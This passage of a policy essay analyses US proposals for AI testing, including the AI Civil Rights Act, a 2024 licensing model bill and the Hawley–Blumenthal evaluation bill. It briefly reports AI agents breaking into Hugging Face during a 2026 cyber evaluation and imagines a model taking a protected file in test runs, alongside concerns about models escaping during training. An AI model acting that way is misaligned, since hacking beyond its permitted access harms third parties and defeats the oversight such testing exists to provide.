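AI Now's demand that companies demonstrate their products are safe before releasing them is close to the stricter proposals for frontier models. It would put the burden of proof on companies, as Gary Marcus wanted in 2023 and as licensing would. AI Now would apply that burden to a far wider range of products and harms.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Four months after the Shadow Report, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which turned many of these demands into a specific testing requirement. The first version died in committee, according to Government Executive (2025). Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced the bill on 2 December 2025. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office, says the bill is meant to prevent discrimination in critical decisions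 and ensure that companies test algorithms before and after deployment. Congress has not enacted it.

The bill combines a ban with a duty to test. According to the ACLU of Oregon, it would bar developers and users from offering, selling or using an algorithm in areas such as jobs and housing if the algorithm caused or contributed to a disparate impact. Legisletter's *H.R. 6356* summarises the testing steps. A company first decides for itself whether its algorithm could plausibly cause harm. If so, an outside auditor has to examine the algorithm thoroughly before anyone deploys it. Those who deploy the algorithm must then assess its effects every year. Companies must send completed evaluations to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 30 days and keep the records for at least ten years.

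An imaginary program, built on the frontier model Heron, ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It could plausibly harm applicants, so the developer hires an auditor. The auditor runs old applications through the program and finds that it recommends 400 of 1,000 white applicants for interview but only 300 of 1,000 Black applicants. Since 1978, federal employment guidelines have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Here, the rate for Black applicants is three-quarters of the rate for white applicants. The auditor traces the gap to the program marking down applicants for gaps in their employment, which do not predict how well people do the job. The developer removes that factor and the auditor repeats the test. A year later, each employer using the program tests it again, because its own applicants may differ from those in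 the auditor's sample.

Heron could have passed every test for hacking and biological weapons before any of this happened, because a frontier evaluation would not normally cover warehouse job applications. The hiring audit would not show whether Heron can break into a network.

The Act therefore also makes testing mandatory under federal law, but for a different kind of system and a different harm. It is tougher in one respect than OpenAI's 2026 plan, which would let a developer release a model after a bad evaluation. A company that sold the hiring program after a bad audit would violate the ban on discrimination, and the FTC would have the audit. The Act isn't a licensing scheme either, because no agency would have to approve the program in advance.

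The process is weakest at the start, where the company itself judges whether harm is plausible and avoids the auditor if it decides the answer is no. The FTC would have two years to write rules on evaluations, and those rules would need to penalize companies that dismiss harm carelessly. Independent auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Civil Rights Act* argues for outside audits because companies' internal checks aren't enough, but Accountable Tech, AI Now and others had already warned that formally independent assessors may soften their findings to keep a good reputation with industry. Third-party audits of frontier models face the same problem.

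The bill drew support both from organisations that had joined the Shadow Report and from others that had not. EPIC, which had helped write the report, is among the endorsers listed by Sen. Markey's office. Wiley and Hewitt, whose organisations had not signed it, spoke for the bill at its relaunch (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2025).

### Does catastrophic risk take attention from present harms?

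The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the idea on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

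The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers assigned one group to read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence, another to read about immediate problems such as bias, and another to read about AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

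Reading headlines about existential threats from AI raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter increase was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. If attention were a fixed quantity, concern about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whether or not they had read the headlines.

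The second experiment did produce some evidence of distraction. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop, so the result may have been due to chance, but it is the study's best evidence for distraction and a reason not to consider the question settled.

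Participants in the experiments could rate both dangers highly, but a committee chair with time for only one AI bill has to choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, which can't reproduce the effects of years of lobbying or of advice from staff who specialise in one kind of risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

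The Insight Forums are limited evidence against the critics' claim that concern about catastrophic risk crowded out discrimination among senators. Only one of the nine forums was on catastrophic risk, and few senators attended it. Others covered work, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and copyright. The senators' roadmap put funding for innovation first and left testing for both catastrophic risk and discrimination to committees. If anything crowded out discrimination in that process, it was more likely enthusiasm for AI and fear of losing to China.

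Critics often argue that talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which distract from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the first step of that argument. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT produced the interest and investment, and rapid development then produced the fears. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract lawmakers from current harms. But a company can do that whether it talks about doom, jobs or medical breakthroughs.

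### Money and staff

Federal frontier testing has received too little money to have taken much from anyone. The roadmap's annual target for AI research and innovation was $32 billion, 3,200 times CAISI's $10 million budget. The senators also asked for money for the institute that became CAISI and for other testing work at NIST, but gave no figure. AI Now's objection was to the $32 billion, which it feared would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure.

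The critics have a stronger argument about staff and expertise. NIST had worked on discrimination before the safety institute existed, and the Shadow Report lists NIST's 2022 publication on identifying and managing bias in AI. CAISI now concentrates on weapons and hacking, so a civil-rights group that wants federal experts to examine a tenant-screening program will not find them there.

The change in 2025 explains much of this. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the AI Safety Institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

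The Trump administration removed the vocabulary of safety advocates from the same document as the language on fairness, so it did not cut fairness to make room for them. Tests for weapons and hacking continued because officials regarded them as national security. In 2026, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that the national-security framing overshadows civil rights. The imbalance he described is real, but ending CAISI's weapons tests would not restore the work on bias.

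The two testing duties also might not use the same staff. Under the AI Civil Rights Act, companies would pay the auditors, and the FTC would write and enforce the rules. Specialists in hacking and biology would do the frontier testing. Congress would have to fund both agencies properly, and it could easily fail to fund either one.

### Laws that omit discrimination or displace state protections

A bill that covers only frontier models will not address most discrimination. The harms the ACLU listed in 2024 come from ordinary products, such as screening software that attaches one person's eviction record to another tenant with a similar name. Much of this software needs far less computation than a frontier model, so it falls below any threshold meant for catastrophic risk. Leaving it out of the bill does not by itself weaken the existing legal rights of a person wrongly refused a flat.

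A federal testing law could do direct damage if it preempted state and local laws. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to obtain a bias audit before using automated hiring tools. Those audits would continue if Congress displaced only state and local laws on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. But if it displaced every state and local law regulating AI, the audits might end at once, and the federal tests that replaced them would cover biological weapons but not hiring.

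Markey and Clarke relaunched their bill with this danger in mind. Whitford (2025) reported in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* that they designed it to set minimum requirements that states could add to. MeriTalk (2025) noted that Republicans were then considering a moratorium on state AI laws in a defence bill, and that 38 states had adopted about 100 such laws that year.

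The critics are right to fear broad preemption, but Congress could pass it without a testing law. House Republicans had proposed a ten-year moratorium earlier in 2025 without any federal testing requirement. A requirement to test for catastrophic risks could make such a measure easier to pass, because its sponsors could claim that Congress had now dealt with AI. Civil-rights groups therefore have good reason to read the preemption clause of a frontier bill first.

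### The safety advocates' reply and cases of joint work

When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote that bias and misinformation were also important and that societies can manage several risks at once. Governments are plainly able to do this, but that is less reassuring to a group that has seen Congress pass no general AI law and might expect only one chance to get one.

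California did not have to choose between regulating catastrophic AI risk and regulating discrimination, although it used different officials and legal powers for each. The Economic Security Project contributed to the Shadow Report, and its advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the state's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but on 29 September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which Encode and the Economic Security Project's California arm also backed. Two days later, separate state regulations on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect.

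The civil-rights groups' demands make it harder for Congress to take up frontier AI testing separately from civil-rights protections. In 2024 the Leadership Conference promised to press for such protections in every AI governance bill. A narrow frontier bill that left state law alone would not set back any of the group's aims, but it would lack those protections. Adding the AI Civil Rights Act's audits would satisfy the Leadership Conference but probably lose Republican votes, since a Republican administration had just removed fairness from NIST's instructions. Safety advocates who want both testing and civil-rights protections would then have to decide whether to accept the narrow bill.

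## Safety advocates' model bill of 2024 and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

Some safety advocates had drafted their own bill before the Senate roadmap left testing to committees. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that worked on catastrophic risk, announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 9 April 2024. The Act was a draft for any member of Congress to introduce. The Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with catastrophic risk fully. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had called for licences in general terms seven months earlier, but the Center's draft specified who would grant them and how long a decision could take.

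### The new agency and the four tiers

A Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would run the scheme, under a head appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*, found strict conflict-of-interest rules. Senior officials could not own AI-related stocks, have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. The agency could also hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base pay in many posts. Blumenthal had worried in 2023 about an agency without scientific expertise, and these hiring and pay provisions were a serious attempt to recruit scientists.

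The bill sorts AI systems into tiers of concern.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with fewer than 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Those above 10^24 operations that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits |
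| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules due within 30 months |

A medium-concern model that scored 80 percent on any of the listed benchmarks would become high-concern, and its developer would have to stop training and report the result. For the top tier, the agency would consider whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was aligned (that it reliably does what its developers intend) and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought no top-tier system could pass with the methods of 2024, so the tier amounted to a ban for the time being.

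### Heron's four permits

Heron, the imaginary model from the hacking test, would be of high concern from the start because it would be near the frontier. Its developer would need separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the trained weights and deployment.

The hardware permit covers one specific cluster of machines. The developer describes how it will protect them from hackers and thieves and how it will check the identity of any customers using them. If the developer later substantially expands the cluster, it applies again.

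To apply for the training permit, the developer must state the greatest capabilities it intends Heron to have, explain why those would be safe, and offer a theory predicting how they will develop. It must also set a maximum computing budget and a schedule, and explain how it would stop the model from escaping during training. If Heron turns out halfway through training to be much better at hacking than forecast, the developer must follow the plan it submitted for such surprises, which may mean halting the run and telling the government. Adding a feature not mentioned in the application requires another permit.

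Three people called "AI judges" decide each application. The agency picks them at random from its pool, and private technical evaluators help them. They can approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions such as an outside audit, attempts to break into the developer's systems, or liability insurance. They have 60 days to score the application, so to release Heron on 1 May, the developer should apply for its deployment permit by 2 March. The bill allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet the 60-day deadline.

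By then the developer also holds a permit for Heron's weights, which depends on how well it can prevent theft and restrict access. For deployment, the panel considers evidence that Heron behaves as intended under plausible conditions, plans to monitor it and shut it down, and whether it could copy itself, speed up AI research or help with catastrophic attacks. The panel sees that Heron took the protected file in six of twenty runs. The bill does not specify whether six is too many, and the agency would write the scoring rules and revise them at least once a year.

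If the panel refuses a permit, the developer can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. A permit covers the final version of Heron and a specified set of users, and the developer must reapply before substantially changing either.

This is the strictest form of licensing, since the authority decides before training as well as before release. Deciding that early has a practical advantage, because a developer that is refused has not yet paid to train the model. But Mowshowitz pointed out that a company could do well on every listed factor and still not know what would get it a permit.

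### Liability, prison and emergency powers

The bill would also make developers strictly liable for harm, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Private citizens and public authorities could sue, courts could award punitive damages, and a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its model's misbehaviour was unforeseeable. The bill would make an exception for good-faith error.

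The bill would make it a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, to train a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly lie on an application, or defy an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz disliked that this gave developers who expected a refusal an incentive not to apply.

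In an emergency, the President could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict hardware or halt frontier AI for up to a year, and any extension would need Congress's approval. The agency's administrator could also act before the President did. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that these powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which would still let the administrator shut down the industry for that long.

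### What the critics attacked

Chilson's objections to the agency's discretion were the best supported. A panel would score applicants partly on their reputation, and Mowshowitz, who favoured licensing in principle, saw that an administration could use this to refuse a permit to Elon Musk or to lock out newcomers. Other clauses would have made the agency hard to correct. It could bring urgent rules into force without the usual wait for congressional review. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could change one threshold by 20 percent and issue it again as a new rule. A court could set aside a stricter standard only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would not create a major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

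Mowshowitz defended the power to issue urgent rules but wanted the 20 percent clause removed. He was right about the clause, because a regulator of fast-moving technology needs to act quickly but can do so while Congress keeps an effective way to overrule it. Chilson added that the agency would fund itself from its own fees and fines, which would give it a reason to levy them.

Both sides exaggerated in describing which systems the bill would cover. Chilson wrote that it would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempted weather models. The section on permits offers a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialised tools, including those for weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars. The form is a light burden, but it is still an application. A weather model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would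 not need to submit one.

The threshold was low, as Mowshowitz also thought. Meta released Llama 3 nine days after the Center published its draft, and the 70-billion-parameter version, which took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations to train, would have counted as at least medium-concern. Anthropic's 2026 proposal starts at ten times the Center's threshold and adds a revenue or spending criterion. Crossing the Center's threshold would have triggered only registration and monthly tests, which would have been manageable for Meta but a nuisance for a university or a startup.

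Open-weight models had the worst prospects under the bill. Chilson objected that open-source projects would have to verify the identity of every user. Green-Lowe answered that these projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. The bill required panels to weigh the benefits of open development and to make no automatic decisions. But it also had them score developers on whether they could trace use of the model, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down, which is impossible once the weights are published. Mowshowitz concluded that an open-weight model could hardly get a permit in the high-concern tier, and he thought that was correct. Chilson was therefore roughly right about the bill's effect on open-source projects, and the fee waiver would not have changed it.

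Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. His claim depends on how far courts treat publishing or running a model as speech, a question they had not settled.

Some readers worried instead that the bill was too weak. Jules Robins, who read it in response to a request from Mowshowitz, thought it would work only if senior officials embraced its purpose. He also thought the bill could miss powerful models that developers described as narrow tools, since a system that learned to predict global supply and demand might learn much else. Mowshowitz thought the appeals process protected against the wrong mistake, because a company could try again after a refusal, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once it had escaped. A political professional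 he consulted considered the draft well made and objected mainly to creating a new agency when an existing one could start sooner.

### No sponsor, and a turn to private auditors

Chilson noted in mid-2024 that the bill had no sponsor in Congress, and no member later introduced it. In July, the Center for AI Policy said in its *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation difficult to pass. It asked instead for more limited measures: cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

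The Center for AI Policy returned to permits the next spring. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) kept the hardware monitoring, the liability rules, a dedicated office and the emergency powers, but would base permits on independent private audits. That made the scheme cheaper for the government and harder to dismiss as bureaucratic. It was still a form of licensing, because developers would need a permit, but the quality of the decisions would depend heavily on an auditing industry that barely existed.

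The Center received very little of the hundreds of millions of dollars that Chilson, in his *Reason* article, had said were behind advocates of this kind. In May 2025 Green-Lowe publicly appealed for donations, saying that the Center's traditional funders had declined to continue and that it would have to shut down within about a month without new money. It appears to have closed soon afterwards.

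### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own testing bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program and supply the information needed for it. They could not deploy a model until they complied. The program would collect evidence on dangers such as loss of control, and the energy secretary would send Congress yearly recommendations.

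Reason (2025) reported that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require companies to submit their models for "testing and approval". According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), a model would have to meet safety criteria before deployment. The bill's wording is milder than either account suggests. It makes deployment conditional on the developer's cooperation with a compulsory government evaluation but sets no score that the model must reach, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model even after a worrying result. These requirements are much weaker than the licences the same two senators had proposed in 2023.

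Senators Hawley and Blumenthal presented their testing bill as more than a defence against catastrophe. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office, linked the testing program to national security, civil liberties and labour protections, and Hawley complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". That week he pursued liability through a separate bill, the AI LEAD Act.

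Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, endorsed the testing bill. Its president, Brad Carson, said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that if the companies are, as they say, building something that may surpass human intelligence, Congress has to get serious about federal oversight. In ARI's announcement, he praised the bill for seeking transparency and accountability from developers at the highest level, and the group noted that the program would produce data for later regulation.

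A more surprising welcome came from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop frontier development worldwide. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's personal view, called the bill an exciting step with a handful of small problems. The author valued it because it would create an institution and let the government see what developers were building. Officials who understand the technology are useful to someone who expects to need an international halt, even if those officials cannot yet forbid anything.

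Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, borrowed the idea for a much longer bill that also covers chatbots and children's online safety. A summary from her office lists an Energy Department program of the same name. This suggests that some Republicans other than Hawley could accept federal testing, at least as part of a package.

The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Commerce Committee. The largest developers do not appear to have taken a public position on it. With no vote in prospect, they had little reason to antagonize its sponsors. The political resistance came from the administration. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) contrasted the proposal with White House warnings that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Handing over information would take a large developer little time,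 so the warning is a stronger argument against a permit system than against this bill.

### The push for a vote in September 2026

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just spoken publicly about the existential risks of their companies' products. The senators cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites and systems, and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

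The incidents are good evidence that developers' own precautions can fail, but weaker evidence for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. The bill's ban applies to deployment, and a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, as the testing organisation METR reported that August. The Center for AI Policy's training permit would have covered the testing stage.

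The letter did not persuade the Republican leadership. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

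### What the advocacy groups ask for

Groups that warn of catastrophic risk differ among themselves almost as much as the companies do. Some have published federal proposals, while others have shown what they would accept mainly by supporting state bills.

| Group | What it has asked for or backed | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | The Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory government evaluation without a veto |
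| Encode | California's SB 1047, then SB 53 | Third-party audits, then published self-tests |
| CAIS Action Fund | SB 1047; funding for federal testing | Third-party audits |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Safeguards for advanced AI; no preemption of state laws | No clear choice |
| Future of Life Institute | Audits with authority to prohibit release | Evaluation with a power to block |
| ControlAI | A regulator that can revoke licences and enforce bans | Licensing, plus prohibitions |

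Encode, which began as a youth organisation, and the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047. The final bill required a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance. It also banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state attorney general could sue to enforce this ban. That is tougher than an audit alone, though the bill did not require officials to approve models before release. SB 53 has no audit requirement. A group may accept less from a state than it would seek from Congress, so these bills indicate the minimum it would want in federal law.

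The Alliance for Secure AI, which the conservative strategist Brendan Steinhauser launched in 2025, is harder to classify. It has put most of its effort into public warnings and opposing federal preemption, and does not appear to have published a testing scheme as detailed as the others'.

In its response to the Senate's 2024 roadmap, the Future of Life Institute called for independent auditors, either in government or accredited by it, who could block a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. The word "audit" understates this power, which is the same as the agency's in the stronger versions of Anthropic's plan, except that the auditors would not need a judge's agreement to use it. The institute also wanted a central federal authority and thresholds that did not depend on computing power alone. In October 2025 it went further and organised a public statement calling for a prohibition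 on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

In its brief for the United States, ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, proposes a regulator that would ban any AI surpassing human intelligence in general tasks. The regulator would also ban systems with dangerous capabilities unless the developer could make a robust safety case. Both bans would apply even to models below the regulatory thresholds. In ControlAI's version for any country, the regulator could also delete a developer's systems and pursue the developer criminally. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of autumn 2026 is closer to these proposals than to any testing bill.

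### Why some accept audits and others want permits or a halt

Much of the disagreement comes from different views of how useful a warning would be. An audit gives the developer time to fix the model and the government time to prepare if the likely disaster is a cyberattack that defenders can contain. But if the likely disaster is losing control of a system more capable than its makers, there may be no second chance, and Khan's objection to a test without a veto applies in full. Fear of losing control leads the Future of Life Institute to propose a power to prohibit release and the Center for AI Policy to start with the training run.

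Advocates can draw opposite conclusions from the poor state of testing. Khan found no accepted way to measure loss of control. An advocate who thinks dangerous systems are some years off can conclude that Congress should pay for better tests and meanwhile require developers to open their records, which is roughly what ARI saw in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Someone who expects those systems soon will see little use in having an auditor apply tests that don't work, and will want the developer to stop until it can prove its case, which is the effect of ControlAI's rule on safety cases. That approach still requires measurement, because a regulator that must forbid AI surpassing human intelligence has to know when a model is approaching that point, preferably before training ends. A ban would therefore need better evaluations than an audit does.

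Politics also changes what groups ask for. The Center for AI Policy switched from proposing government panels to proposing private auditors after a year without a sponsor, and Encode moved from supporting SB 1047 to supporting SB 53 after the first bill was vetoed. Neither shift shows that the group had become less worried about the danger. An advocate can support an audit law because it is the most a legislature will pass, then campaign for permits the following year.

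A permit system requires confidence in whoever runs it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria, although Congress had given no one the power to license them. Under the Center's model bill, the President would have appointed the agency's head, and the agency would have written its own scoring rules. Advocates of permits therefore need Congress to put at least the main grounds for refusal into the statute. Otherwise, the agency could refuse a permit to the developer of a safe model for reasons unrelated to safety.

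## Frontier developers' opposition to binding federal rules in 2025

In March 2025, two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Google, asked the White House for voluntary federal testing and relief from state laws, six months before Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their mandatory testing bill. The companies were responding to the Trump administration's February request for comments on a national AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, the plan was meant to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The argument over state laws had begun in 2024, when California came close to enacting SB 1047.

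### SB 1047 and the case for leaving it to Congress

California's SB 1047 would have required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should make such rules because frontier models affect national security. He argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that this bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta's main complaint was that developers might be liable for what other people did with open models.

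Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but he doubted that it would. He also noted that Kwon's letter did not object to any particular provision. The national-security argument has some merit, because a state has little access to classified knowledge about weapons and cannot easily judge whether a model provides real help with them. But this is an argument for a federal law of similar strength, and a company that relies on it should support such a law when one is proposed.

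Three weeks before Kwon's letter, OpenAI had endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in statute but left testing voluntary. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced a bill that would have required federal review of frontier models before deployment. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear to have endorsed it or the next year's Hawley–Blumenthal bill. In practice, leaving the issue to Congress therefore meant that developers faced no binding rule.

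Anthropic instead asked for amendments to SB 1047 in July 2024, including the removal of penalties that could apply before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted many of the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In an essay that October, it said it preferred a federal law but accepted that states might have to act if Congress was too slow.

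### What the companies asked the White House for

Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the big developers did not all want the same things from the Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, perhaps through a remade AI Safety Institute. The government could test models on its own secure premises, coordinate standards for evaluating them, and compare American models with foreign ones.

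In return, participating companies would get classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection for whatever they disclosed. They would also get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier-model security. OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

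Congress would thus have had to pass a law that restricted the states but left developers free to decline testing. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, joined the scheme and federal testers reported that six of twenty break-in attempts succeeded. The developer could release Heron anyway and keep its exemption from state law, because OpenAI did not propose requiring participants to do anything after a bad result. The exemption would still have been an incentive to take part, since companies that stayed out would have remained subject to state law. The public would have benefited more if keeping the exemption had required developers to fix the problems testers found.

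Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) also called for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models, but did not make preemption conditional on a developer's participation in testing. Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary evaluations for the major risks, and thought federal expertise was most valuable on weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models", though in a passage about foreign governments.

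Google proposed "home government" testing, in which a developer would work with its own government on narrow assessments of national-security risks, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own tests. This would make a voluntary test commercially valuable, and perhaps unavoidable for a developer that wanted foreign customers. But other governments would have to trust the American testers, and they would have less reason to do so if an administration could cut back the testing programme at will.

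Google also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Together with preemption and voluntary testing, this would have left little legal pressure on developers, who could have declined testing and avoided lawsuits if their models helped somebody carry out an attack.

Anthropic (2025) went further than OpenAI or Google on testing. It wrote that if there was evidence of critical national-security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". Because the government would first need the capacity to produce and judge that evidence, Anthropic asked it to keep the AI Safety Institute, have NIST develop evaluations with the intelligence and defence agencies, and secure classified computing for the tests. Its recommendations on testing did not include relief from state law.

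Anthropic already had some of that evidence. In the same filing, it reported "concerning improvements" in the ability of its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to support aspects of biological weapons development. It had found these improvements in its own tests and confirmed them in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. It did not say how much more evidence would justify a legal requirement.

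Meta focused on open-weight models. In a passage quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, it argued that export controls on them would take the United States out of the AI race and let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the world's standard. Meta (2024) had already told the Commerce Department a year earlier that American open models would serve the country's economic and security interests.

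Microsoft, Amazon and the other four companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that sent its own reply. The forum (2025) described the science of AI security and safety as "still nascent", said many questions remained about how best to test frontier models, and asked the government to keep investing in the science. The immaturity of the science is a stronger reason to fund testing before Congress writes detailed test requirements into law than to let developers refuse the tests that already exist.

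### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith gave their views on government approval in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. But the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), shows that the chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked Biden-era plans for audits and risk assessments and complained that many in the industry "foolishly have supported such paternalism".

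Cruz later asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Smith agreed and warned against "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", which he said would slow innovation.

Altman's answer, often used as evidence that OpenAI had changed its mind, covers less than some accounts suggest. In the exchange, Cruz asked about government approval, which a testing law need not involve. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, introduces the answer as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release.

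Cruz's examples, SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act, didn't require government approval either. The AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate those models themselves. Cruz also said SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although California's legislature passed it before Newsom vetoed it.

Altman's explanation had little to do with testing and did not cover how long a safety test would take or what it would cost. He named computing power, algorithms and data as the inputs that AI needs, and argued that if rules held American companies back on any of them, people would use better products made elsewhere. That is a reasonable worry about limits on training data or obstacles to building chip factories.

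Altman and Smith differed slightly when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Smith said yes, but added that standards go to NIST for adoption and don't necessarily originate there. Altman later said he was "totally fine" with a government body adopting standards that industry had worked out, though he was nervous about setting them too early. In 2023, he had wanted a government agency to set the safety standards and independent experts to check models against them.

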